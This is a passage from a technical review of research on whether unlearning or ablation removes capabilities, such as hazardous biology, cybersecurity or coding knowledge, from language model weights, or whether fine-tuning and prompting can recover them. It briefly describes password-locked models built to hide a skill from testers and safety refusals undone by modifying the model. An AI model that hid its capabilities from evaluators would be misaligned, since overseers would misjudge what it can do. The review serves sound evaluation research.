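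TAR, which trains models to resist fine-tuning, is the exception. Only one of nine fine-tuning runs raised its model's score by more than ten points. Che and colleagues call this robustness unremarkable because the model had lost most of its fluency. That loss is a good reason not to use the model, but it doesn't explain the resistance, since Gradient Difference damaged fluency just as much and its model's score still rose from 25% to 67%. Perhaps TAR did remove something, or perhaps longer fine-tuning would overcome its resistance, but sixteen steps are too few to tell.

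The experiment is also relevant to testing a model on a private server, where outsiders can change only the input. Che and colleagues examined 65 unlearned versions. In 64 of them, the better of two fine-tuning tests scored at least as high as the best input-based test. When the UK AI Security Institute tried its own private input-based method, fine-tuning scored at least as high in 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore usually gives the more cautious estimate of what an unlearned model can do, but not a strict upper bound. All these versions came from one model, and others may behave differently.

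### Fine-tuning that covers a skill

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) offered an early explanation for such fast recovery in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They studied small networks whose skills they knew exactly, because they had either written the skill into the weights as a program or taught it with artificial data.

In one task, the network counts how often the letter *a* occurs in a string. The researchers then fine-tune it to count the letter *b*, using strings in which *b* always occurs, say, two more times than *a*. The network could learn to count *b*, but there is a shortcut. If f(x) is the number of *a*'s in string x, it can output

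$$g(f(x)) = f(x) + 2$$

A user who asks for the number of *a*'s now gets a wrong answer every time. The network still counts them correctly, but it changes the count before outputting it. Jain and colleagues call the added step g a *wrapper*.

Three kinds of evidence suggest that fine-tuning usually adds a wrapper around the original skill and leaves the skill itself in place. A *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, could still find the original answer inside the fine-tuned network. Retraining on a sample of the original data brought the skill back within a few steps. Removing a few weights or neurons often made the network perform its original task again.

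Contrary to the usual logic of ablation, deleting weights in the last result brings a skill back, because those weights had kept it out of the output. A change in score after a deletion, in either direction, doesn't show where the skill is.

These networks were tiny, although Jain and colleagues found similar results in language models trained on simple children's stories. The fine-tuning they studied used small training steps and wasn't designed to destroy capabilities. Their work makes wrappers a plausible explanation for the recoveries in larger models, but it doesn't show that every unlearning method produces a wrapper.

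### Which text brings forgotten content back

A model sometimes recovers forgotten material after fine-tuning on text that doesn't contain it. Researchers call this *benign relearning*. BLUR, an earlier benchmark, attributed it to topic, with more material returning when the new text is closer to the forgotten subject.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found two flaws in that comparison. The BLUR experiments gave each model one pass through its fine-tuning set, so larger sets meant more training steps. They also measured recovery only at the end of the pass, although recovery can peak earlier. When every set was used for the same number of steps and the highest score during training was counted, most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. For a model that had unlearned the *Harry Potter* books, "lorem ipsum" filler produced about as much recovery as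 text about Harry Potter.

The filler result is harder to interpret than it looks because the researchers measured recovery by how many word sequences an answer shared with the original model's answer. A damaged model that starts writing normal sentences again will share more of these sequences, even if it gets the facts wrong.

Their main experiment avoids this problem. It uses TOFU, a set of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 fictional authors. The researchers took a model that had learned the whole set and made it unlearn ten of the authors. They then fine-tuned it on one of two sets of questions and asked it for each forgotten author's full name, given details such as place and date of birth.

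The on-topic set asked about the same authors' birthplaces, jobs and so on. The other set asked for full names in the same form of words, but about different authors. To measure how alike two sentences look, Yoon and colleagues use

$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one sentence into the other and |s| is a sentence's length. Similarity to the test questions averaged 0.45 for the set with the same wording and 0.23 for the on-topic set.

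Fine-tuning on the similarly worded questions restored more names than fine-tuning on the on-topic questions for all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the on-topic questions restored no names, however long it lasted, while the similarly worded questions restored names within a few steps.

The model's recall of the forgotten authors' names after fine-tuning is unusually clean evidence that the forgotten content was still in the weights. The model can't have learned the names from the fine-tuning text, which never mentioned these authors, and the names exist nowhere outside TOFU. It's also very unlikely to have guessed them, because an answer counted only if it contained the exact full name. Oddly, the on-topic questions worked worse, even though they contain the names.

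Yoon and colleagues explain this by looking at which words the unlearning had suppressed. The original answers all began with a stock phrase, such as "The full name of the author is", followed by a name. During unlearning, the loss on the stock phrase grew faster than the loss on the name. The model had mostly unlearned how to begin the answer, so a little practice at beginning such answers brought back the names.

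Something similar could happen when experimenters ablate a coding region. Much of any program consists of brackets, keywords and other routine syntax. Kum and colleagues rank weights by their effect on predicting whole programs, so the ranking may favor weights that produce this syntax. If so, a model without those weights would fail every problem on HumanEval even if it retained the knowledge needed to solve some of them. Nobody appears to have tested this.

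### Defenses that slow recovery

If rigid wording is the weak point, varied wording should help, so Yoon and colleagues had another language model rephrase the forget-set questions before unlearning. After 50 steps of unlearning on the rephrased questions, fine-tuning on the similarly worded set no longer brought back any names. The model also kept more of its other abilities, partly because it needed fewer unlearning steps.

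A second defense concerns the directions in which unlearning moves the activations. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, recorded a model's activations on the forget set and split them into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along each. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along these, and fine-tuning reversed those changes most easily, often by more than 90%. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive an approximate formula for the share of a change that T steps of fine-tuning undo:

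$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\, T}$$

Here σₖ² is the variance along direction k and c is a constant. Suppose one direction has a hundred times the variance of another. Fine-tuning that undoes 99% of the change along the first direction undoes only about 4.5% along the second.

They therefore designed an unlearning method that avoids the dominant directions, and combined it with an earlier method that treats the weight updates in a similar way. They tested it with a design by Deeb and Roger, in which a model first unlearns a whole set of facts, then is fine-tuned on 80% of them and tested on the other 20%. The table shows accuracy, in percent, on the facts left out of fine-tuning.

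| Subject | Original model | RMU: unlearned → fine-tuned | Combined defense: unlearned → fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7 → 54.6 | 25.9 → 31.6 |
| Hazardous biology | 64.0 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 22.8 → 26.4 |
| Dates of 20th-century events | 68.4 | 33.0 → 64.3 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

The defended models stayed close to their unlearned scores and lost at most 1.3 points on MMLU, compared with 8 to 20 points for RMU. With a different setting, fine-tuning didn't raise the biology score at all. This is much better evidence of removal than any fluent model in Che and colleagues' comparison provides.

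Avoiding the dominant directions accounts for less of this than the paper's summary might suggest. When Xiao and colleagues removed random directions instead of the dominant ones, cybersecurity accuracy after fine-tuning was 37.6% rather than 31.6%. The paper also reports that fine-tuning raised accuracy by 17.7 points with random directions removed and by 5.7 points with the dominant ones removed. But the version with random directions removed started at 19.9%, about five points below the score from guessing, so the first five points of its rise needn't involve any knowledge.

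The formula predicts that fine-tuning will also undo a change along a low-variance direction, though after more steps, so it doesn't imply that the capability is gone. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that fine-tuning can't reliably rebuild these directions however long it lasts, but both arguments assume the network is approximately linear. Their main results come from one kind of fine-tuning test, and they leave prompts that elicit hidden knowledge to future work. The defense therefore increases the effort an attacker needs, but by an unknown amount.

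*BLADE*, an unlearning method from Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), keeps the original content in the weights by design. It trains only a small LoRA correction to each matrix, and the researchers mention as a practical benefit that switching the correction off restores the original model. BLADE still outperforms the competing methods on most of the standard unlearning benchmarks they ran, so those benchmarks evidently don't measure whether the content has been removed from the weights.

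On TOFU, after unlearning 1% of the authors, BLADE's model gives the forgotten answers an average probability of 0.002, compared with 0.166 for a model retrained without those authors. The retrained model's score is higher because some of the answers are partly guessable. A score far below what real ignorance would produce suggests suppression, as with the edited model that got every arithmetic question wrong. BLADE resisted most attempts to extract the answers by rewording questions, but it performed worse when Toufikuzzaman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the original forget set. This fine-tuning test is weak evidence either way, because the training data contained the answers.

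### Recovery without training

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that even ordinary questions can expose supposedly unlearned material. They surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used separate questions for what the model should forget and what it should keep, although real questions often involve both. They then made small, harmless changes to popular benchmarks, without clever prompts or access to the weights. Some changes revealed information the model had supposedly lost, and others made it fail on material it was meant to keep.

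*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested rewording more systematically, on the same eight methods that Che and colleagues compared. Most of the unlearned models were robust to it, with ELM the clear exception. The ELM version of Zephyr-7B answered about 30% of the biology questions correctly, but adding irrelevant text before each question raised this to 57.3%, not far below the original model's 66.5%.

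RMU passed all of these tests. Rewording the prompts didn't help, and linear probes found no useful information at any layer. Jang and colleagues take this as a sign of real removal. But in Che and colleagues' experiments, a Llama model unlearned with RMU regained 70% of its lost score after brief changes to the model, and RMU did no better in Xiao and colleagues' experiments. The models differ, so these results don't directly contradict those of Jang and colleagues, but they show that a probe that finds nothing is weak evidence of removal.

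A probe can fail in this way because it reads activations, so it can't detect knowledge that the current input doesn't activate. In the earlier toy network y = g·Wx, a probe that reads y finds nothing when g is zero, although W still holds every fact. RMU fills the residual stream with noise in a middle layer, so a later layer that stores a fact may never receive the input needed to retrieve it.

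Some researchers deliberately build models that hide a skill. A *password-locked* model, for instance, uses a skill only if the prompt contains a password, and otherwise performs like a weaker model. Anyone who tests it without the password will wrongly conclude that it lacks the skill. Such models are useful for checking elicitation methods. If a method can't elicit a skill from a model known to have it, the method's failure on an ablated model is very weak evidence that the skill is gone.

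Models that refuse dangerous requests are a milder and much more common case. Che and colleagues ran similar tests on eight models whose developers had trained them to refuse, and could overcome the refusals in all of them by changing the model. Yoon and colleagues found that this kind of safety training was far easier to undo than unlearning.

### From unlearning to ablation

One objection is that unlearning is gentler than ablation. Unlearning usually changes many weights slightly, and BLADE leaves the original weights unchanged, while setting a weight to zero destroys its value. Zeroing the millions of weights in a code region could destroy a lot of information, which fine-tuning can recover only by learning it again.

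This difference is the best reason to think that an ablated model might recover more slowly. But deleting weights removes a skill only if the skill was stored in those weights and nowhere else, and Kum and colleagues' experiments don't establish either condition. If the weights only carried the skill to the output, or if other weights hold a second copy, the deletion leaves most of the skill intact.

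There is also a reason to expect both operations to hit the same kind of weight. Many unlearning methods follow gradients, and so do the scores that locate a region. Take the toy network again, with g = 1 and N = 1,000 facts wᵢ of length 1 in the columns of W. Suppose a developer unlearns them all by pushing every answer toward zero:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|g\,w_i\|^2 \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial g} = g \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = \frac{g^2\, w_i}{N}$$

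One unlearning step of size 1 takes the gain g from 1 to 0, so the network answers nothing, but it shrinks each fact's column in W by only a thousandth. Training on a single fact then raises g to 0.999, which restores all 1,000 answers to 99.8% of their original strength. The gain changes so much more than any column because it contributes to every answer, while each column contributes to only one. For the same reason, the gain ranks high when weights are sorted by weight times gradient, so an experimenter who zeroed the top-ranked weights could end up with almost the same network as the developer who unlearned. The resemblance will be looser in real networks, which don't have one gain for a whole subject.

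Dhoka and colleagues removed whole layers from small language models, and the models still recovered. But the researchers had chosen layers that seemed unimportant, not layers they had linked to a particular skill.

If Xiao and colleagues are right about dominant directions, ablating spectral outliers might be one of the easier deletions to undo, because it also targets the strongest directions. This is only a guess, since their analysis concerns activations while the outliers belong to the weight matrices, and the two sets of directions may differ.

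Of the unlearning results, the speed of recovery is the least likely to carry over to programming. Most of the experiments tested factual knowledge, often with multiple-choice questions, where slightly better access to that knowledge raises the score immediately. HumanEval instead requires complete working programs. After Dhoka and colleagues removed layers, math returned much more slowly than function calling, and programming might return more slowly still.

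Seven of the eight unlearned Llama models failed the target test and then regained at least 70% of the lost score, and six of those seven could still write fluently. So a collapsed score alongside intact general ability can't by itself show that a capability is gone, whichever method caused the collapse. But the analogy with unlearning is weak evidence about whether the ablated Mistral-7B would start programming again, or after how many training steps. Only retraining the ablated model could show that.

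## How to tell recovery of an old capability from learning it anew

Suppose someone zeroes the coding region of Mistral-7B, fine-tunes the ablated model on 500 Python programs and finds that it can solve HumanEval problems again. Those programs may have restored access to what the model already knew, or they may have taught it to program. Models acquire skills by training on examples, so the skill's return doesn't prove that any of it survived the ablation.

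Much of the evidence on recovery, including that of Lo and colleagues and Che and colleagues, is open to the objection that the model may have learned the capability anew. A fast return doesn't rule this out, because a model that knows English and arithmetic might learn programming quickly without ever having seen a program. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that relearning tests lack a reliable baseline. Without one, we can't tell how few training steps would count as recovery.

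If the budget B allows fine-tuning on 500 programs, an altered model that programs well afterwards has the capability under B, whether fine-tuning recovered it or taught it anew. But the possibility that the model learned it anew limits what anyone can conclude about the ablation. If a model that had never seen a program would reach the same score from the same 500 examples, the ablation may have removed the original capability completely.

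Experimenters can check whether fine-tuning recovered an old skill or taught a new one by testing for something the fine-tuning data doesn't contain, or by fine-tuning a model that never had the skill on the same data.

### Testing on facts left out of the fine-tuning

The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine that it dated from 1949 instead, and that a developer trained a model on texts giving that year and then made it unlearn the fact. By Deeb and Roger's definition, unlearning has removed the date only if the final weights would be the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols,

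$$I\big(U(\theta);\, Y\big) = 0$$

where Y is the correct answer, θ is the trained weights and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. The mutual information I is zero when neither quantity gives any clue to the other. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from the rest of what the model knows.

This definition concerns a network's weights, not its outputs. When g is set to zero, the toy network y = g·Wx outputs zero for every input. But W would still be different if the facts were different, so by this definition the network has not lost the facts.

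Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger test for it indirectly. They fine-tune the unlearned model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the rest, a design that Xiao and colleagues later used. The facts must be independent, so that learning some doesn't help the model infer the others. Knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980, for example, doesn't help anyone work out when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain. If the model recalls the facts left out of the fine-tuning, the information must have already been in the weights. Yoon and colleagues' recovery of fictional authors' names was convincing for the same reason.

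Fine-tuning a model on some of the facts it unlearned can bring back others. The unlearning suppressed the facts together, so undoing the suppression for the taught facts may undo it for the rest.

Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with four sets of facts. Three sets cover facts the model learned in its original training: the years of 20th-century events, MMLU questions, and WMDP questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity. To limit overlap, they fine-tuned on some groups of MMLU subjects and tested on another, and they cut the WMDP set from 3,260 questions to 785 by removing near-duplicates and questions that test a skill. The fourth set pairs random names with random birth years, which they first taught the model. Each run used 628 questions for fine-tuning and 157 for testing.

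They tried three unlearning methods: RMU, which scrambles activations, Gradient Difference, which raises the loss on the unwanted facts, and training on false answers. For the main results, they set the strength of each method so that accuracy on other material fell by at most 5%. They then measured

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on untaught facts, after fine-tuning}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on the same facts, after the same fine-tuning}}$$

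The rate was above 88% for all three sets of facts from the original training. The original model gets the same fine-tuning, so gains from practice with the question format alone don't count toward the rate.

However, the recovery rate gives credit for guessing, since the questions are multiple-choice. Suppose the original model scores 70% (an invented figure). Random guessing would score 25%, for a recovery rate of 36%. The published rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, which is 81% of the original margin over guessing. So the published rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned, but most of it did.

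In the main control, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never learned any of the birthdays, fine-tuned it on four fifths of them, and got a best score of 31.2% on the rest. They report the best result across six learning rates and six passes through the data, chosen by the test score itself, which inflates the results a little. The control's 31.2% is also a best score, so choosing the best run seems to add only a few points.

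Deeb and Roger couldn't run this control for the other sets, because no version of Llama 3 was trained without text about the 20th century. Whether the facts in those sets are independent depends on how carefully they were chosen, and mistakes are easy to make. An early version of the birthday set accidentally listed a few names twice, with different birth years, and fine-tuning on it brought back birthdays after all three unlearning methods. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and the recovery rates for Gradient Difference and for training on false answers both dropped below 35%.

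No model can score more than 100%, so a rate below 35% means an accuracy below 35%, hardly better than that of the model that never learned the birthdays. These two methods may really have removed most of the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added in a short fine-tuning run are stored more superficially and are easier to erase. If so, benchmarks that first teach a model invented facts, such as TOFU, may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from the original training.

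To check that their test can find hidden facts, Deeb and Roger built a model that serves the same purpose as a password-locked one. They taught it birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers. They then froze that half and trained the second half to suppress some of the birthdays but not others. Because the first half was frozen, the suppressed birthdays must still have been in it. After this training, the model's accuracy was 35% on the suppressed birthdays and 82% on the others. Fine-tuning on some of the suppressed birthdays raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

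The test could still miss facts that are hidden separately in a network, because restoring one would not restore the others. It is also hard to apply to programming because, as Deeb and Roger note, fine-tuning on any set of programs will teach the model something about the programs in the test.

A partial solution is to test arbitrary details, such as the names of functions in a particular software library and the order of their inputs. An experimenter could fine-tune an ablated model on programs that never use the library, then ask the model about the library. A good score would show that some knowledge of programming had survived, but not that the skill of putting a program together had.

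### Comparing with a model that never had the skill

For a skill that can't be split into independent facts, the experimenter needs a *never-trained control*, a comparable model that never learned the skill. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch, so they controlled exactly what each one saw. One network with 100 million parameters learned from a billion tokens each of English and Korean. Its control had the same design but learned only from the English. In a parallel experiment, one network learned all four arithmetic operations, and its control learned only addition and subtraction.

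They then used *distillation*, which trains one network, the student, to give the same next-token probabilities as another. They trained two students to match the English-only control, one starting from the weights of the network that knew Korean and the other from random weights. Both ended up with almost the same output probabilities as the control, on Korean text as well as English.

Finally, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned both students and the control on Korean for 500 steps, at several learning rates. The student that started with the Korean network's weights learned Korean quickly, while the one that started with random weights learned it about as slowly as the control. The arithmetic experiment had the same result, and both results held at every learning rate.

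Before this fine-tuning, the two students behaved almost identically, and they then received the same data. Only their weights differed, so the faster student's weights must have contained something useful for Korean that its outputs didn't reveal. Models that behave alike can therefore differ in what their weights contain.

The faster student may simply have been a better network in general. In the language experiment, its starting weights came from training on twice as much text as the control's, which might help with any new language. Comparing it with a network trained on English and, say, Finnish would have tested this. The arithmetic experiment makes this explanation less likely because its control trained for the same 1,000 steps, with extra English text in place of multiplication and division.

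The speed of relearning also depends on how much of the old weights remains. Lee and colleagues took a network that had unlearned Korean and mixed its weights θ with random noise N:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

Here β sets the size of the noise, and α runs from 0 (keep the old weights) to 1 (discard them). Distillation then brought each network back to about 95% of the unlearned network's performance on English. Networks relearned Korean more slowly as α increased. At the strongest setting, they resisted relearning about as well as a network trained without the unwanted data.

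Distilling an ordinary unlearned model into a randomly initialized student also slowed relearning, but the student also learns some of any capability that unlearning left in the teacher. The arithmetic model unlearned with RMU still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, compared with 1.3% for the best method. Its student relearned faster than the control, though more slowly than the unlearned model.

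### The savings ratio

A comparison with a never-trained control can be turned into a number, the *savings ratio*. Choose a target score s, count the training examples each model needs to reach it, and divide:

$$S(s) = \frac{\text{examples the never-trained control needs to reach } s}{\text{examples the altered model needs to reach } s}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the altered model's past gives it no advantage over the control, and a ratio of 20 means that it needs only a twentieth as much data as the control. The choice of control determines how much of that advantage comes from the skill itself.

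The numbers in the next table are invented. Suppose a matched control has never learned to program but has good general skills, such as following instructions and keeping track of nested brackets. It needs to train on 8,000 programs to reach 30% on HumanEval. A poorly matched control that has read only children's stories needs 12,000 more programs to pick up the general skills, or 20,000 in all.

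| State of the ablated model | Programs it needs | Savings against the matched control | Savings against the poorly matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming intact but cut off | 400 | 20 | 50 |
| Programming erased | 8,000 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Programming intact but cut off, general skills damaged | 10,400 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

In the second row, no programming ability has survived, but the poorly matched control still gives a ratio of 2.5, entirely because of general skills that the ablation didn't affect. A poor control can therefore make erased content look as if it had survived. In the third row, all the programming knowledge has survived, but the matched control gives a ratio below 1 because the model first needs 10,000 examples to repair its general skills. This kind of general damage can make surviving content look erased.

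A good control for Mistral-7B would be expensive, because it would require training a similar model on the same text with all the code removed, including the code on ordinary web pages. Training on code may also improve a model's reasoning in other areas. If so, even this control would have weaker general skills than the ablated model, and the ratio would be too high.

For small sets of facts, it is easy to make a good control, a model that never saw those facts. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, used a one-billion-parameter Llama model and TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors. Their control was trained on 90% of the authors and never saw the other 10%. They also trained a model on all the authors and made it forget the same 10%, using several methods, including RMU and NPO, which trains a model to make the old answers less probable. Their own method,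 *Forget-Retain Pruning*, set 3% of the weights in the MLP blocks to zero, choosing weights that mattered more for the authors to be forgotten than for the others.

This pruning ablated located parameters, and Chen and colleagues then retrained the model. Their experiment is a small version of the missing one on the coding region, but it tests facts rather than a skill.

They measure how much of each answer the model can produce without help. If a model needs the first 12 tokens of a 20-token answer to complete it correctly, its *extraction strength* is 1 − 12/20, or 0.4. The table shows extraction strength during fine-tuning on all the authors, including the forgotten ones.

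| Passes through the data | Never-trained control | RMU | NPO | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.084 | 0.649 | 0.200 | 0.161 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

All the models were trained on the same examples, so we can compare passes instead of numbers of examples. The control takes ten passes to reach 0.365. The RMU model reaches it within one, so its savings ratio is at least 10. The NPO model takes between three and five passes, for a ratio between 2 and 3.3, and the pruned model takes between five and ten, for a ratio between 1 and 2.

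The control was fine-tuned on the same answers, so teaching alone can't explain why the altered models were ahead. Even the pruned model seems to have kept some knowledge of the authors, although Chen and colleagues had tried to delete the weights that stored it. How much it kept is less clear, because the ratio of the control's passes to the pruned model's depends on the target. For a target of 0.126, the control needs five passes and the pruned model needs between one and two, so the ratio rises to between 2.5 and 5. Pruning also lowered the model's combined score on everything it was meant to retain, from about 0.59 to 0.41. If the model had to repair that damage before it could relearn the authors, these ratios understate what survived.

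### When nothing comes back

A relearning test that fails looks like evidence of removal, but it can fail for other reasons. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B, with hazardous biology and cybersecurity as the target. To see where each method had changed the network, they averaged the squared gradient of every weight over a set of texts and compared the resulting list F before and after unlearning:

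$$\text{shift} = \frac{\|F(\theta) - F(\theta')\|}{\|F(\theta)\|}$$

They did this for texts on the target subject, texts on related subjects that the model should still know, and Wikipedia articles. They call a method *globally destructive* if its shift on the Wikipedia articles is at least three quarters as large as the larger of its shifts on the other two sets of texts. If no shift reaches 1.5%, they call the method a *no-op*.

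They then fine-tuned 11 of the models on 50 documents about the target subject, making five passes through the data. The table lists the accuracy of some of these models. Guessing would score 25%.

| Unlearning method | Where the network changed | General questions after unlearning | Biology after unlearning | Biology after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 65.7 | 69.8 | |
| Obliviate | Almost nowhere | 65.9 | 70.0 | 70.7 |
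| DPO | Mainly on the target and related subjects | 64.1 | 64.1 | 69.8 |
| RMU | Mainly on the target and related subjects | 64.7 | 32.9 | 69.4 |
| Adaptive RMU | Mainly on the target and related subjects | 61.4 | 26.9 | 68.7 |
| Gradient ascent | Everywhere | 26.8 | 24.7 | 24.7 |
| LoKU+FILA | Everywhere | 25.3 | 23.4 | 24.8 |

The model produced by gradient ascent regained the fewest points, which would make gradient ascent the best method by that measure alone. But the model can't answer general questions either. Ataee and Triantafillou conclude that such models recover little because they have already collapsed, and don't count the failure to recover as resistance. The Obliviate model also gained almost nothing, because Obliviate had not lowered the biology score at all.

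Ataee and Triantafillou measure recovery in points of accuracy and report that models with larger shifts on the target subject tended to regain more. That may mostly reflect how much each model had lost. The DPO model regained only 5.7 points in biology, but it had lost only 5.7. All five models that had changed without collapsing regained at least 97% of the biology score they had lost. A relearning test should therefore measure recovery as a share of the loss, and it can't be used on a model that has lost almost nothing.

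Chen and colleagues added random noise to the MLP weights of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its cybersecurity score fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%, and after fine-tuning on other material it was 53.5%. Judged only by how much the score changed during fine-tuning, the noise would rank as more robust than their pruning method, even though the model had almost nothing to regain.

The Llama results can't show whether a collapsed model still contains the target knowledge, because 50 documents may be too few to repair a model that badly damaged, and Ataee and Triantafillou tried only one strength of fine-tuning. In Zephyr-7B, another model they tested, gradient ascent also reduced general accuracy almost to chance, but the same fine-tuning raised the target score by 16.5 points.

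Chen and colleagues provide stronger evidence. Gradient ascent had reduced their small Llama model's extraction strength for the forgotten authors to 0.033, and its combined score for everything it was meant to keep to zero. They then fine-tuned it for one pass on only the authors it was meant to keep. The combined score rose to 0.596, and extraction strength for the forgotten authors rose to 0.392. After the same fine-tuning, the control that had never been trained on the forgotten authors stayed at an extraction strength of 0.059. The fine-tuning data contained none of the missing answers, and the control shows that they could not be inferred from it. So the model still held much of what it had learned about the forgotten authors, even when it had apparently lost everything.

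The fine-tuning recipe can also be at fault. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the same RMU model for one pass under many settings. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and the *optimizer* is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The table shows some of the results.

| Optimizer | Learning rate | Extraction strength of the RMU model | Combined score for other material |
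|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | | 0.035 | 0.581 |
| AdamW | 0.000005 | 0.047 | 0.584 |
| AdamW | 0.00001 | 0.461 | 0.587 |
| AdamW | 0.0001 | 0.134 | 0.445 |
| SGD | 0.0001 | 0.035 | 0.581 |
| Adagrad | 0.0001 | 0.597 | 0.590 |

The lowest learning rate produced almost no recovery, but doubling it produced a large one. Raising the rate another tenfold damaged the model and hid most of the recovery. Plain gradient descent (SGD) recovered nothing. An experimenter who had tried only SGD, or only the lowest learning rate, would have concluded that RMU removes knowledge.

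Chen and colleagues disregard any setting in which no model recovers by at least 0.10, because such a setting can't distinguish robust unlearning from weak fine-tuning. This precaution is sensible, but it works only if the comparison includes a model that still holds the content. If every model had lost it, the rule would disregard every setting. A model built to hide known facts, like Deeb and Roger's half-frozen one, meets this requirement.

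The choice of fine-tuning data also matters, because fine-tuning can't change a weight whose input is zero on every training text. The weight's gradient is proportional to its input, so it is zero too. Chen and colleagues use this to explain why some edits survive fine-tuning on unrelated material. In one test, RMU was used to make a three-billion-parameter model forget some authors and keep others. One pass of fine-tuning on the authors it was meant to keep raised extraction strength for the forgotten authors only from 0.034 to 0.058. When the fine-tuning data also included the forgotten authors, extraction strength for them reached 0.810.

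Fine-tuning an ablated model on ordinary prose might not restore its ability to program, because prose may hardly activate the connections that need repair. Leaving the target content, here code, out of the fine-tuning data makes recovery less likely but more convincing if it happens. Including it makes the test more sensitive, but researchers then need a control model that had not learned the capability before fine-tuning, so they can tell recovery from new learning.

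### Interpreting a relearning test

Which conclusion a result supports depends as much on the controls as on the score.

| Result | What it favors |
|---|---|
| Facts absent from the fine-tuning data return, and a never-trained control can't learn them from that data | Survival |
| The skill returns many times faster than a well-matched control learns it | Survival |
| A fluent model that learns other things normally relearns the skill as slowly as a well-matched control, under settings that restore hidden content in another model | Removal |
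| The skill returns after training on examples of it, and there is no control | Neither |
| The savings ratio is slightly above 1, and the control lacks general skills | Neither |
| Nothing returns, and the model's general ability has collapsed | Neither |
| Nothing returns in any model under the same settings | Neither |
| The score doesn't rise because it had hardly fallen | Neither |

Evidence for removal is harder to get than evidence for survival, since the next recipe someone tries might recover the capability. For a whole skill, the best examples of removal in these experiments are the networks that Lee and colleagues trained by distillation, starting from random or heavily noised weights. This method discarded most or all of what was in the old weights, while zeroing a coding region leaves more than 99% of a model's weights unchanged.

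## What evidence would support a claim that a capability is absent

A relearning test covers one fine-tuning recipe at a time, but a developer who publishes an ablated model as safe makes a claim about everything users could do with it. Others can check that claim only if the developer names the capability, the budget, the score that would count as having the capability, and the chance that the test would miss it in a model that has it. The table compares the usual HumanEval test with a checkable claim. The numbers in the last column are invented.

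| Part of the claim | The usual HumanEval test | A checkable claim about Mistral-7B without its coding region |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Writing short Python functions | Writing short Python functions, on new problems |
| Budget | One prompt, one answer, no training | Any prompt, 100 attempts per problem, fine-tuning on up to 500 programs |
| Score that counts | Not stated | Solving more than 2% of the problems |
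| Error rate | Not stated | At most a 5% chance of passing if the claim is false |

Choosing which score to count is hard because a model can do well on multiple choice without the knowledge being tested. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing scores 25%, so a model that knows no biology could score 46%. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version of the test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. When they attacked their models by disturbing the activations, scores rose on multiple choice but not on the second version, so the attack may have taught the models to exploit the format rather than brought out any knowledge of biology.

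### What a zero shows

Suppose an ablated model would solve a share p of all problems like those in HumanEval, and that the 164 problems are a random draw from them. The chance that it fails all 164 is (1 − p)¹⁶⁴. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/164} \approx 0.018$$

If a model scores zero on HumanEval, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is 1.8%, because a higher rate would produce a score of zero in fewer than one test in twenty. People wrote the HumanEval problems by hand rather than sampling them at random, so the bound may not hold for other kinds of programming. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the model would have to fail about 3,000 problems in a row.

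The bound applies only to the prompt and decoding method in the test. Suppose the tester had instead sampled one random answer per problem, and the model's true average success rate was 1.8%. If the model had a 1.8% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, 100 independent attempts would solve about 84% of the problems at least once. If it always solved 1.8% of the problems and never solved the others, 100 attempts would still solve only 1.8%. A score of zero on single attempts is compatible with both cases.

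### More methods, some of them held back

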